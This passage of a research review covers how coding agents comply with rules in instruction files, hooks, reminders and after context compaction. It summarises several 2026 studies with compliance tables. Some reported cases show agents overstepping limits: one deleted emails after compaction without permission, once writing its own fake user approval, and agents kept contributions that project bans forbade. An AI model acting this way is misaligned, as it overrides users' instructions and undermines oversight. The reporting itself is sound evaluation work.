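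Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, tested almost the same rule in four different wordings. They used 86 Python tasks from 10 projects that already had an instruction file, and added one sentence as the file's last line. The sentence required the comment `# @tracked` directly below the first line of every function the agent added or changed. They ran each wording three times per task on four combinations of harness and model, for a total of 4,128 sessions.

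A session counted as compliant only if every added or changed function had the comment. The count excludes sessions in which the agent added or changed no functions. The table shows the percentage of compliant sessions, with the wordings shortened.

| Style | Wording | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Add the comment to every function you add or modify | 78.0 | 71.6 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
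| Explanatory | The same, because an audit system uses the marker | 77.2 | 49.4 | 20.4 | 0.8 |
| Conditional | If you add or modify a function, add the comment | 64.2 | 35.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Prohibitive | Never add or modify a function without the comment | 70.7 | 17.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The two Claude models ran in Claude Code. The other two, open-weight models that anyone can download, ran in a harness called qwen-code. The conditional wording did worse than the prescriptive and explanatory ones in all three combinations where wording made a significant difference. The spread was 14 points for Claude Opus 5 and 54 points for Claude Sonnet 5. These rates aren't comparable with McMillan's, because one set is scored by function and the other by session. An agent that marks 15 of 16 functions scores 94% by function and zero by session.

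Sonnet 5's 17.3% may not carry over to the migration rule, even though both rules are worded as prohibitions. The rule in this study requires the agent to do something extra for every function, while the migration rule requires it to refrain from an edit. Tsuchida and colleagues also tested only one sentence per style, so another prohibition might do better.

The paper's explanation for why agents followed the conditional wording less often is that the agent must first judge whether its own action meets the condition. If that is right, showing the rule at the moment of action should help, because the harness makes that judgement for the agent. The evidence for this explanation is thin, though, because the prescriptive sentence contains the same condition ("every function you add or modify") and agents followed it more often.

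The size of the wording effect is a serious problem for studies of timing. If researchers rephrase a rule when they move it into a hook, a careless comparison could attribute the whole effect of the new wording to timing. Tsuchida and colleagues left out purely descriptive sentences, the style Anthropic recommends for text that hooks add, so they report no rate for it.

The two open-weight models stayed below 21% with every wording. Because they ran in only one harness, the cause could be the models, the harness or a combination of the two. Harnesses place the instruction file in the prompt in different ways, so a developer who sees rates this low should first check that the rule reaches the model in the intended form.

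### The rule's place in the context

Moving a rule into a hook also changes the kind of message that carries it. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 60 coding tasks, each with several user messages. Every model did every task three times, for 2,160 runs. Each task included 25 to 35 rules, spread over up to five places. Across all tasks, the paper judged compliance with 256 different rules. The figures below combine all 12 models.

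| Place of the rule | Rules followed |
|---|---|
| Tool description | 83.1% |
| Project file, such as CLAUDE.md | 79.1% |
| Skill description | 78.6% |
| System prompt | 73.6% |
| User's request | 54.5% |

Each rule went only where a developer might plausibly put it, so different places held different rules. The table therefore does not show that a tool description is the best place for a rule. In addition, all of the scored rules in the user's request went against what agents do by default, but not all of those in other places did. Huang and colleagues therefore treat these figures as descriptive.

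To find out what agents do by default, the study reran tasks with the rule withheld and supplemented the results with existing labels. On rules that opposed these defaults, all 12 models scored 3.6 to 7.4 points below their overall scores, which include rules they would have followed anyway. Comparisons of delivery methods therefore need rules that agents don't already follow by default. If an agent adds a new migration without having seen the migration rule, its behaviour cannot show whether one way of delivering the rule works better than another. The marker comment avoids this problem because agents never write it unprompted.

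A separate, smaller experiment by Huang and colleagues did control for place. They put two contradictory rules in different places, recorded which one the agent followed, and then swapped the rules. Across nine mostly older models and four pairs of rules, the agent clearly followed one rule over the other in 889 of 916 runs. The system prompt, the project file and the user's request tied for first, with a mean rank of 2.22. Tool descriptions ranked next at 3.78, then skill descriptions at 4.56.

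The user's request did not rank first on its own, even though it is the last of the five in the context. This counts against a simple version of the argument for point-of-action delivery, in which the most recent text always prevails. The evidence is weak because the experiment covered only text present near the start and four conflicts over style, and only six of the nine models individually showed the full ordering.

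Tool descriptions ranked first in the first comparison and second to last in the one with conflicting instructions. These results are compatible because an agent may readily follow a rule on its own but drop it when a more authoritative message contradicts it. Neither comparison tested text that a hook places beside a tool result, so how much weight agents give that text remains unknown.

The scoring in the main comparison is also uncertain. A language model, GPT-5.2, was used in 86.8% of the verdicts. When Claude Opus 4.7 judged a sample again, its verdicts matched GPT-5.2's in only 62.1% of 116 comparable cases, not much more than expected by chance. Differences of a few points between rule placements therefore mean little. The conflict experiment avoids this problem because it used only programmed checks.

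### When the file contradicts the code

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) found that text at the start has much more influence than the results so far might suggest. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file called for one convention and the existing code used another, such as `print` in the file and logging in the code. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project. Each feature required four or five choices between the conventions, and a script classified what the agent wrote.

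Across 160 runs, the agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the two in 79 of its 80 runs but still followed the file in most choices. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 final replies. In 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them.

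The file had more influence than the code, even though the file came at the start of the context and the code came later, when the agent opened it. Recency alone therefore can't explain the result. Xu and Wu's explanation is that the file arrives as an instruction and the code as tool output, which models learn to rank lower. The results fit that explanation, but the experiment never presented the same sentence both as an instruction and as tool output. Existing code also isn't a command, so the result is weak evidence of how a model would treat an explicit rule placed beside a tool result.

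In another 160 runs, the researchers added one sentence to the user's own instruction file to tell the agent to follow the existing code when code and documentation disagreed, and to list the inconsistencies in its final reply. This file reaches the model in the same early message as the project's file. With this addition, 91.4% of the choices followed the code. No agent rewrote existing code, and the tests passed in every run.

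The second half of that sentence is the best evidence here for static delivery. The agent read it at the start and had to act on it in its last message, and all 160 final replies reported a conflict. Without the sentence, Codex had reported a conflict in only two of 80 runs. But the projects had just three to eight modules and each run added one feature, so this doesn't show that an agent would still follow the instruction in a session as long as the migration example.

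These agents followed the file in 90% of choices, while McMillan's agents marked only about two thirds of their functions, partly because these were newer models and partly because their rules were easier to follow. An agent that has to report a message must choose `print` or logging anyway, whereas adding the marker comment is an extra action for every function. The subject of the rule also mattered, as Claude Code followed the outdated file in fewer than half of its choices about amounts of money and about configuration. No experiment has separated these causes.

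### Task success is a different measure

In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured whether instruction files help an agent fix bugs, but not whether the agent follows the rules in them. They ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects in which a solution has to pass the project's tests. The agent first tried each problem three times without rules. The researchers kept the 58 problems it solved once or twice, since rules had the most room to make a difference there.

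The agent solved 50.0% of these tasks without rules, 58.6% with rules for the wrong kind of programming, and 63.8% with either a carefully chosen set of rules or three instruction files drawn at random from GitHub. The researchers suggest that simply having rules makes the agent work more carefully.

No single set of rules differed significantly from the baseline. The researchers' evidence is that all seven sets beat it, which would be unlikely if each comparison were an independent coin toss. But the comparisons aren't independent, because all seven share one baseline, and an unluckily low baseline would make every set look good. In the researchers' second experiment, on the same 58 tasks, the agent solved an average of 60.3% without rules over three runs, so much of the apparent gain may be chance.

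That second experiment also varied the number of rules. With 50 rules, the agent solved 66.7% of the tasks, so a longer list did not visibly hurt. This is weak evidence against the worry that a crowded file makes the agent worse at its main job. The solve rate doesn't show whether the agent followed any of the rules, because an agent could ignore the entire file, or edit an applied migration, and still pass the tests.

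Higher compliance can even come with lower success. When Zhang and colleagues removed rules one at a time from a set of 18, the agent did better without the rule to read existing test files, though the difference could be chance. With the rule in place, the agent may have obeyed it and spent effort on reading that the task didn't need. The agent did 20 points worse without the rule against refactoring unrelated code.

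The researchers conclude that developers should prefer prohibitions to positive instructions. This doesn't contradict the low compliance with the prohibitive wording that Tsuchida and colleagues found. They tested how often agents met one demand when it was worded in different ways, while this study tested how rules with different content affected bug fixing.

### How much timing could improve

The compliance rates limit how much better timing could help. With the prescriptive wording, Opus 5 missed at least one function in 22% of sessions, so moving that sentence to the moment of action could raise compliance by at most 22 points. For Sonnet 5, the maximum gain was 28 points with the same wording and 83 with the prohibitive wording. A report that moving a rule raised compliance by 30 points is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model and the exact wording of the rule given at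 the start.

These ceilings may be too low for the rules that developers most want to deliver late. The agent has to use the marker comment rule throughout the session, starting with the first function, while the migration rule may go unused for 79 steps and then apply once. None of these experiments tested a rule like the migration rule at the end of a long session, when static delivery would presumably be weakest.

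These experiments can measure the compliance gap for a given model and rule, but they cannot show whether presenting the rule at the moment of action would close it, because every controlled test of compliance had the rule in the context from the start. Inserting the rule again may help an agent that omits a required comment because the rule is far back in the context. It may do nothing if the agent gives the rule too little weight or copies its own earlier functions that lack the comment. The compliance rate before the insertion would be the same in each case.

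## Tests of remembering and reminding in long sessions

The usual argument for showing rules at the point of action is that a model can have a rule in its context and still fail to act on it when it applies. The experiments on instruction files cannot confirm this because they record only whether the agent complied. An agent that breaks a rule by editing migration 0042 may be unable to find the rule among 158,000 tokens of tool output, or it may be able to recite the rule when asked but not connect it with the edit.

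Psychologists distinguish *retrospective memory*, which is recalling something when asked, from *prospective memory*, which is acting on a standing intention when the occasion arrives, without being asked. In a retrospective test of the phone-number session, a tester would stop the agent at step 80 and ask for the project's rule on applied migrations. In a prospective test, the tester would let the agent continue and check whether it edits the file. If agents pass the first test and fail the second, they can recall the rule but don't act on it, and showing it at step 79 could prompt them to.

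### A benchmark of unprompted warnings

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 1,265 tests of prospective memory built from conversations between a user and an assistant. Early in each conversation, the user mentions something that will matter later. Unrelated talk follows, until a later message (the cue) makes the earlier remark relevant. In most tests, the assistant passes if it raises the matter without being asked.

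The tests come from 488 scenarios of five kinds: objects or settings the user may forget, deadlines, the user's own rules, interrupted tasks, and temporary security shortcuts in code. Only 144 of the tests involve code. The researchers dropped scenarios that GPT-4.1 could not solve from the two key messages alone, and those where it could guess the right warning from the cue alone. A failure in the full conversation therefore suggests that the surrounding text interfered.

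In one coding scenario, a developer mentions at 15:18 that they commented out `@require_admin`, the line that lets only administrators delete users, to trace a fault. At 18:18 the developer says the login feature is ready and asks the assistant to push it to production for a midnight rollout, without mentioning the line. The assistant should warn the developer that the line is still commented out, because releasing the code would let any logged-in user delete any account.

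The scenario has two other versions. In the overloaded version, the developer also asks how best to set up a gradual rollout, which gives the assistant something else to answer. In the negative version, the developer notices the missing line at 18:09 and says they are putting it back. The assistant then passes if it gives no warning at 18:18, because a warning would be a false alarm.

A hook on the push command could handle all three versions by checking the file and warning only if the line is still commented out. But somebody would have had to write it between 15:18 and 18:18, because the hazard arose during the session. Hooks and path-scoped rules suit hazards that developers know about in advance.

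The table shows the percentage of tests passed, as judged by GPT-4o. Its verdicts matched those of two human annotators in 93% to 94% of 104 sampled replies. GPT-5.2 ran at its high reasoning setting.

| Model | Average length in tokens | Plain | Overloaded | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2,500 | 73.4 | 36.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40,000 | 51.2 | 23.2 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 2,500 | 92.8 | 64.1 | 62.6 |
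| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 40,000 | 61.7 | 34.8 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,500 | 98.2 | 91.6 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40,000 | 92.6 | 78.3 | 39.8 |

GPT-5.2 gave nearly every warning it should have, but it also raised false alarms in more than half of the negative tests. Some of its success may come from warning too often. When the researchers told it, on a smaller set of tests, that false alarms carried a heavy penalty, its score on negative tests rose from 41.7% to 55.0%, but its score on overloaded tests fell from 92% to 57%.

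Outside the coding tests, the system prompt instructed the assistants to watch for forgotten objects, approaching deadlines, rules about to be broken and unfinished tasks. Without that instruction, they might have given fewer warnings.

To compare the two kinds of memory, the researchers wrote a question for each of the 440 scenarios outside the coding group. Each question, such as "Where did you put the laptop charger?", follows the same conversation as the corresponding prospective test. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered at least 98% of these questions correctly at every length up to 100,000 tokens. But its rate of unprompted warnings fell from over 90%, when it saw only the key messages, to under 40% at 100,000 tokens. The rate for the thinking version of Qwen3-235B fell from 96% to 44%.

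These results support the usual explanation, since the models had the information and did not use it. They also fit Bui's impression from OpenDev that instructions fade during a session. However, the matching question names the charger, which gives the model something to search for, while the cue often shares no words with the earlier remark. Part of the gap may therefore come from difficulty finding the remark rather than failure to act on it. Inserting the remark at the right moment would help with both problems, but the benchmark does not test this.

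Length may not be the only cause of the decline. In another experiment, Qwen3-235B had to solve a competition math problem before the cue arrived. It gave about 76% of the warnings after roughly 3,000 tokens of reasoning and about 40% after 50,000. Among runs with 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, it gave 47.1% of the warnings when it had solved the problem and 37.8% when it had not.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that hard problems use up capacity the model needs for remembering, but the evidence that difficulty has an effect in runs of equal length is weak. With 272 solved and 143 unsolved runs, a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.07. That test also treats repeated runs on the same problem as independent, which can overstate the evidence. If the conclusion is right, an agent stuck on a difficult bug might forget rules sooner than one doing an equally long but easy job.

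### Rules that resemble the actions they govern

GPT-4o's performance barely declined in one kind of scenario, where the user had stated a rule. It still gave about 90% of the warnings at 100,000 tokens. In one example, the user resolves not to place any takeout order above $50 and later asks for help ordering sushi for $85.

The researchers attribute this to the cue repeating words from the rule. The cue and the rule shared at least one content word in 95% of these scenarios, compared with 2% to 6% of those about forgotten objects, deadlines and interrupted tasks. The shared words may remind the model of the rule without any help from the harness. But rules are also a different kind of remark from the others, so the benchmark cannot show that the shared words are responsible.

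If the explanation is right, the migration rule should be fairly easy to remember, because both the rule and the path of the file the agent is about to edit mention migrations. A rule that every customer-visible change needs a changelog entry should be harder to remember, because the code for a button mentions neither customers nor the changelog. Showing the changelog rule at the right moment could help more, but its trigger would also be harder to write, since no path or command reliably identifies a customer-visible change.

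Triggers based on semantic similarity may fail in the same cases. In one set of tests, a search returned the six earlier messages most similar to the cue. For deadlines, these included the relevant remark in 56.6% of the plain tests and 15.4% of the overloaded ones. For single rules, and the first of the two remarks in if-then scenarios, the rates were 95.5% and 69.9%. The search always found the remark in the coding tests, but this is weak evidence because those conversations averaged only nine messages and the search returned six.

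Keeping important facts always in context worked better than searching for them. GPT-4.1 passed 51.6% of all tests with the search, 60.0% with the whole conversation, and 62.3% with a memory system that kept up to 2,000 characters of selected facts in the system prompt and searched for the rest. Those selected facts resemble a short instruction file, which suggests that keeping rules in the system prompt can work well if the file contains only what matters.

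Adding a request to the user's original remark also recovered some of the loss when the researchers retested GPT-4.1. For many rules, the user asked the assistant to speak up and stop them if they were about to break the rule. At 40,000 tokens, this raised the score for rules from 90.2% to 98.5% on plain tests and from 57.1% to 83.5% on overloaded ones. For forgotten objects and settings, the plain score rose from 31.5% to 80.6%.

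The added request came at the start of the conversation, so the improvement didn't depend on late delivery. Project rules usually say outright what the agent must do, so the higher scores are the better guide to them. The overloaded tests are probably closer to coding than the plain ones, because a coding agent is usually doing other work when a rule applies. Even so, the analogy is loose, because these assistants had to warn a user, while a coding agent has to change its own next action.

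### When compaction removes the rule

A model cannot remember a rule that is no longer in its context. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how well a user's standing instructions survive compaction. Their agent test used six instructions, including one to draft emails but never send them. They built histories of about 100,000 tokens by joining recorded agent sessions and put an instruction in the first user message.

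The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b then received a request that tested the instruction, such as emailing Sarah that the user would be late. It had tools for drafting and sending, so the researchers could see which one it called. The study had 50 histories. If every instruction ran with every history, there would be 300 cases per condition, but the paper does not give the total for this test. GPT-5.4 judged the outputs. The main percentages exclude outputs too unclear to judge, and the range shows the result if all of those counted as failures or as successes.

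| What the model received before the request | Compliance rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Full history without the instruction | 27.8% | 20.7–46.3% |
| Full history with the instruction at the start | 73.4% | 62.7–77.3% |
| Summary of the history that contained the instruction | 31.8% | 27.3–41.3% |
| Summary of the history without the instruction, followed by the instruction | 99.7% | 98.7–99.7% |

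After compaction, the model did little better than if the user had never given the instruction. In most cases, the instruction was evidently missing from the summary. With the full history, the model still had the instruction word for word but broke it in about a quarter of cases. The usual argument for point-of-action delivery is about these failures with the full history.

The instruction worked almost perfectly when it came right before the request, but this does not show that timing alone accounts for the 26-point difference between 73.4% and 99.7%. The last condition also replaced 100,000 tokens of history with a summary, and summaries of such histories averaged under 900 tokens, so the model had far less to read. The experiment did not include a condition with the instruction at the end of the full history, which would have tested timing separately.

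A second experiment shows how often agents ignore a rule that they have just received. The researchers asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b to go through an inbox of 460 emails and suggest deletions, but told it "don't act until I tell you to". Compaction took place once the context passed 100,000 tokens. The researchers then continued each of 20 sessions in five ways, each time using a different phrase to tell the agent to keep going. None of the phrases gave it permission to delete anything.

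The agent had deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations. It did so in 28 of the 75 (37%) whose summary omitted the instruction and in 2 of the 25 (8%) whose summary kept it. Losing the instruction was therefore the main problem. However, the 100 continuations share only 20 summaries, so they provide less evidence than 100 separate sessions would.

When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 continuations. In one, it wrote text that looked like the user's approval and acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation while already calling the deletion tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. The summaries may have encouraged the deletions, since at least one described the task as deleting emails.

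The repeated instruction came at the start of the continuation, which could run for nearly 100,000 more tokens. This was closer to static delivery than to showing the rule at the moment of deletion. A harness that refused deletion calls until the user approved them would have prevented all 13 failures.

These losses affect instructions typed into the chat more than those in a project's main CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code rereads after compaction. The experiments compact each session only once, but the next section describes a probe of cue-anchored delivery that compacts each session repeatedly.

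Asking the summariser to keep the rules helps, but not reliably. In a test with long chat histories, researchers told it to preserve every standing instruction. The share that survived rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3-30B. A developer who uses a PreCompact hook to make this request should therefore check that the summary includes the rules. Quoting the exact rule in the request might work better, but the researchers did not test that.

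Storing the rules outside the summary worked much better. The researchers had a small model read each user message, save any standing instruction to a list, and add the list after the summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the instructions, depending on the kind of session. Compliance on multiple-choice tests was between 93.4% and 96.3%. This method restores the whole list after compaction, without predicting which rule the agent will need next.

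The benefit appears smaller in the study's evidence from real coding sessions. Wang and colleagues collected 126 constraints from GitHub issues, along with the sessions in which coding agents worked on those issues. No summarising method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. When the model had to choose between a compliant and a violating response after compaction, it still chose the compliant one in 80% to 86% of cases. Adding the constraint after the summary raised this to between 93% and 98%, a gain of 8 to 17 points depending on the method.

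In the agent test, the corresponding gain was 68 points. The difference may be partly because the coding agents had worked with the constraints in view, so their earlier work could reveal what the constraints required. Some constraints may also match what a model would do anyway. The formats also differ, and choosing between two written responses is easier than noticing a problem while working. The coding result is still a reason not to expect a gain of 68 points for ordinary project rules.

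### A second agent that decides when to remind

A harness can also let another model judge whether the agent needs a reminder. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, ran a memory agent beside an unchanged working agent. Before each step, the memory agent received the task description, the last eight messages and its own store of notes. It worked in two phases:

1. It updated the notes. Some recorded lasting facts and requirements, while others recorded what the working agent had tried and how it had turned out. A private field tracked progress and unresolved risks.
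2. It wrote a short reminder based on the notes or chose to say nothing. Its instructions encouraged it to speak only if a note was likely to affect the next decision, for example because the agent was about to break a requirement.

Each reminder appeared only in the next request to the working agent, so reminders did not pile up in the context. They also arrived before the agent wrote its next action, unlike text from a PreToolUse hook. In the phone-number session, the memory agent could see at step 79 that the working agent had just opened migration 0042. If its notes contained the migration rule, it could restate the rule before the edit at step 80. But it would have to guess that an edit was coming, because it could not tell from the read what the working agent would do next.

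The memory agent was Claude Opus 4.6. With its help, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45.9% of 85 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 37.6% without it. Sonnet tried each task once, so the gain amounts to seven tasks. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, Sonnet's success rate over 278 conversations rose from 55.0% to 61.8%.

These figures measure task success, not compliance, though some τ²-Bench tasks require the agent to follow company policy. In one, a customer claimed Gold status although the records showed a regular membership. Sonnet without reminders paid compensation based on the claim, while Sonnet with reminders relied on the records. But the reminders also covered bugs, failed commands and unfinished work, and the results don't show how much of the gain came from following rules.

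Some of Sonnet's gain may come from having a stronger model look over its work. When Opus 4.6 was also the working agent, the gains were 2.4 points (two tasks) on Terminal-Bench and 2.5 points on τ²-Bench. The tests of modified versions, all with Sonnet on τ²-Bench, also suggest this. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Version | Airline | Retail | Telecom | All conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
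| No memory agent | 68.0 | 49.1 | 55.3 | 55.0 |
| Full system | 78.0 | 57.0 | 57.9 | 61.2 |
| All notes shown at every step | 74.0 | 52.6 | 57.9 | 58.6 |
| A reminder at every step | 72.0 | 58.8 | 59.6 | 61.5 |
| Guidance without stored notes | 62.0 | 54.4 | 66.7 | 60.8 |
| Mem0, a general memory product that searches stored notes | 68.0 | 59.6 | 58.8 | 60.8 |

Wu and colleagues favour the full system because it scores highest when the three domains are weighted equally. Over all conversations, though, it scored slightly below the version that always gave a reminder and only 0.4 points above the one without notes. Random variation could explain differences this small. The full system's own retail score was 57.0% in this comparison and 58.8% in the main one, a difference of two conversations.

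The experiment therefore suggests that a second model's comments help, but it does not establish that choosing when to withhold them matters. The evidence for selecting which notes to show is somewhat stronger, since the full system scored 2.6 points higher than the version that showed every note.

The results also depend on the quality of the memory agent. In a separate test on terminal tasks, an untrained memory agent with 27 billion parameters lowered the working agent's average score from 0.709 to 0.693. After the memory agent was trained on examples and then on task results, the score rose to 0.734. Even the stronger Opus memory agent sometimes presented guesses too confidently or prompted unnecessary checks. A fixed rule from a path-scoped file avoids this risk of misstating the project's policy, but it can appear when the agent doesn't need it.

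### Training a model to work without reminders

If a model fails to use what is in its context, training may fix the problem at its source. Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *OPRD*, propose On-Policy Reminder Distillation, which trains a coding agent to behave without reminders as a copy of it behaves with them. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, and first trained it on successful coding sessions. They then trained it on 2,000 examples of following reminders. The last stage used two copies of the resulting model, a student and a teacher:

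1. The student attempts a coding task without reminders, and the task's tests decide whether it has succeeded.
2. If it succeeds, training makes it more likely to repeat what it did.
3. If it fails, the researchers' software writes reminders based on the attempt and the test results. One reminder covers the whole session, and others apply only to the reply after a particular tool result.
4. The teacher reads the student's failed attempt with the reminders inserted. At each token, it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens.
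5. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, although the student never sees the reminders.

For failed attempts, the training objective is, in simplified form:

```
average over tokens of
KL( student(next token | history)  ||  teacher(next token | history + reminders) )
```

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. In this direction, the penalty is largest when the student gives a high probability to a token that the reminded teacher gives a low one. Suppose the student is about to edit migration 0042, and the teacher has been given a reminder that schema changes belong in a new file. The teacher would give the edit a lower probability, and training would make the student less likely to start it.

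Training raised the model's average success rate on three sets of programming problems from 36.6% to 47.9%, with no reminders given during testing. The first two training stages brought the rate to 41.6%, and the last stage added the remaining 6.3 points. The last stage used reminders but also trained the model on its own successes. The main experiments include no version without reminders, so they do not show how much of the 6.3 points came from the reminders. On 200 other tasks, errors such as ignoring a tool's output or changing code beyond the task fell from 446 to 222.

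Reminders during the session raised the original model's success rate only from 36.6% to 39.2%, much less than training did. One reason is that the model often ignored them. Luo and colleagues inserted reminders right after detecting a relevant error, but the original model corrected or avoided the error in only 45.8% of cases, compared with 77.1% after the second training stage. A model this small, at least, may ignore even a well-timed reminder.

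Better training could reduce the need for reminders that only draw attention to text the model already has, and may make the remaining reminders more effective. After the second training stage, reminders during the session raised the success rate by 4.9 points, compared with 2.6 for the original model from reminders tied to particular tool results alone. The 4.9 points also include the effect of the session-wide reminder, which may have helped by conveying information from the final tests. The main experiments do not test reminders on the fully trained model, so they do not show whether it would still benefit from them.

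This training targets habits that are useful in almost any project, such as responding to errors and checking edits. A repository's rules may differ from those of other projects, and its developers may change them next week. Training cannot teach a model that migration 0042 ran on the production database yesterday, so the harness still has to supply that fact. But a model that reliably acts on what it has read might need to see it only once, at the start.

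## Experiments that change when or how the same rule is shown

Several 2026 studies change when or how an agent gets roughly the same information. Most of them also change something else, such as the wording, the number of attempts or the amount of text.

### Rules that agents have to find

Many open-source projects now have rules about contributions made with AI. They often keep them in a file such as CONTRIBUTING.md, which harnesses don't usually load, so an agent has to look for them. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested whether agents do. They gave four agents 106 real issues from 49 projects and asked for a fix, including a description for the pull request (the request that a project accept a change). Each issue tested one kind of rule:

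- **Refusal:** the project does not accept contributions made with AI.
- **Disclosure:** the contributor must say that AI helped.
- **Verification:** the contributor must run certain checks before submitting.
- **Handoff:** a human must do a particular step, such as opening the pull request.

Without help, the agents opened the file containing the rule in only 12 of 347 runs. Of the 248 violations, 242 came from runs in which the agent never opened it. Even without reading the rule, some agents did what it required by default. GPT-5.5, for example, ran the required checks in 23 of 25 runs.

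Yang and colleagues then tried three ways of telling the agents about the rule. The *reminder* was one sentence at the end of AGENTS.md, which the harness loads at the start: "AI-assisted contributions must comply with this repository's AI contribution policy." It mentioned the policy but not its requirements. The *quote* was the exact clause, placed in AGENTS.md instead of the reminder. For the *feedback*, they waited until an agent had finished and broken the rule, then sent one message in the same session naming the clause and asking the agent to fix its submission.

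The reminder and the quote are static, and the feedback resembles a hook on the Stop event that detects violations without error, so none of these shows the rule at the moment of action. The table shows the percentage of runs that complied.

| Rule | Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | No help | 23 | 17 | 40 | 37 |
| | Reminder | 14 | 31 | 60 | 37 |
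| | Quote | 20 | 60 | 76 | 77 |
| | Feedback | 81 | 55 | 96 | 97 |
| Verification | No help | 54 | 4 | 92 | 42 |
| | Reminder | 48 | 8 | 84 | 46 |
| | Quote | 46 | 8 | 92 | 42 |
| | Feedback | 97 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Refusal | No help | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Reminder | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| | Quote | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| | Feedback | 13 | 7 | 0 | 23 |
| Handoff | No help | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Feedback | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

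Most figures are based on 25 to 30 runs, but those for handoff are based on 9 or 10, and the study has no usable handoff estimate for the reminder or the quote. The feedback rows also include runs that had complied without feedback.

The paper concludes that all three methods raise compliance with disclosure and verification rules to 77–100%. The table supports this only for feedback, and even with feedback, GPT-5.3-Codex reached only 55% on disclosure. The reminder and the quote barely changed compliance with verification rules.

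The quote did help with disclosure. Across the four agents, 35 of 120 runs complied without help and 70 of 120 complied with the quote. Since the agents almost never opened the policy file, most of this gain probably comes from having the rule in context at all. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not improve, perhaps partly because it sometimes named the wrong company. Both it and GPT-5.3-Codex signed some contributions as Claude, which counts as a violation. A harness could prevent this by writing the disclosure itself, since it has the name of the model it is running.

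The verification results don't isolate the effect of timing. GPT-5.3-Codex ran the checks in 2 of 26 runs when the clause was in AGENTS.md from the start, and in all 27 cases when feedback at the end named the clause. That feedback also included a statement that the agent had broken the rule and a request for a correction, and the agent got another attempt with nothing else to do. To test timing alone, the harness would have to show every agent the bare clause just before the agent finished, without indicating whether it had complied.

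### Why agents keep work that a rule forbids

No method got agents to follow refusal rules reliably. Agents declined to contribute in 3 of 116 runs when the ban was quoted in AGENTS.md. When they were told in feedback to withdraw a finished contribution, they withdrew it in 13 of 117 runs.

Yang and colleagues argue that agents follow instructions that extend their work but resist those that undo it. They suggest that training rewards agents for finishing tasks and never for stopping. Their explanation fits the feedback results, since the patch already existed when the message arrived. It fits the quote less well, because those agents had the ban before they had written anything to undo.

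The conflict between the user's request for a fix and the project file's instruction not to provide one may explain more. Agents may have sided with the user. They may also have read the ban differently from the researchers, who counted commits and a completed pull-request description as a submission even though nothing left the test environment. An agent could reasonably think that the ban allowed it to prepare a patch for the user and only forbade sending the patch to the project. The study would count a violation even if the agent fixed the bug and warned the user about the ban.

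The evidence is too weak to support the paper's other claim, that stronger models are less likely to withdraw. The paper bases this on GPT-5.5 withdrawing in 0 of 30 cases and GPT-5.3-Codex in 2 of 30, a difference of only two runs. The results also don't favour telling agents early or late. GPT-5.5 refused three times when it had the quote at the start and never withdrew after feedback, while Sonnet 4.6 never refused when it had the quote at the start but withdrew seven times after feedback.

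The migration rule is probably easier to follow than these bans. It forbids editing migration 0042, but the agent can still give the user longer phone numbers by writing a new migration. A ban on AI contributions leaves no way to do what the user asked. Researchers who test showing rules at the moment of action should therefore report results for prohibitions that leave an alternative separately from results for those that require the agent to stop.

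Yang and colleagues recommend enforcing bans and human-approval requirements outside the agent, for example with an automatic check that blocks the merge. They did not test whether showing the agent a ban just before it commits would help. Even if it did, the compliance rate would have to rise a lot before a project could rely on the agent to follow the ban.

### Notes that the harness delivers

In *Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha, 2026), the harness used the cue-anchored method described earlier to deliver notes containing facts about a codebase, not rules. Claude Sonnet 5 had to add a feature to Apache Camel, a large Java project. A store held four notes that an earlier session could plausibly have left, including one warning attached to a particular file.

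In one run, the agent had tools for searching the notes and instructions on how to use them, but nothing delivered the notes automatically. The agent never called these tools in 114 turns. Three other runs automatically delivered notes to the agent, two through hooks and one through a proxy, a program that adds text to requests on their way to the model.

At the start, the hooks showed the agent a short index of three notes, because the fourth didn't fit the budget. They then inserted the warning when the agent first touched the file it concerned, about 20 seconds into one run and seven minutes into the other. The hooks raised no false alarms in either run, across 40 and 35 checks. This is a modest test, because only one note was attached to a file and the system suppressed repeats. A project with fifty overlapping path patterns would give the hooks many more chances to fire wrongly.

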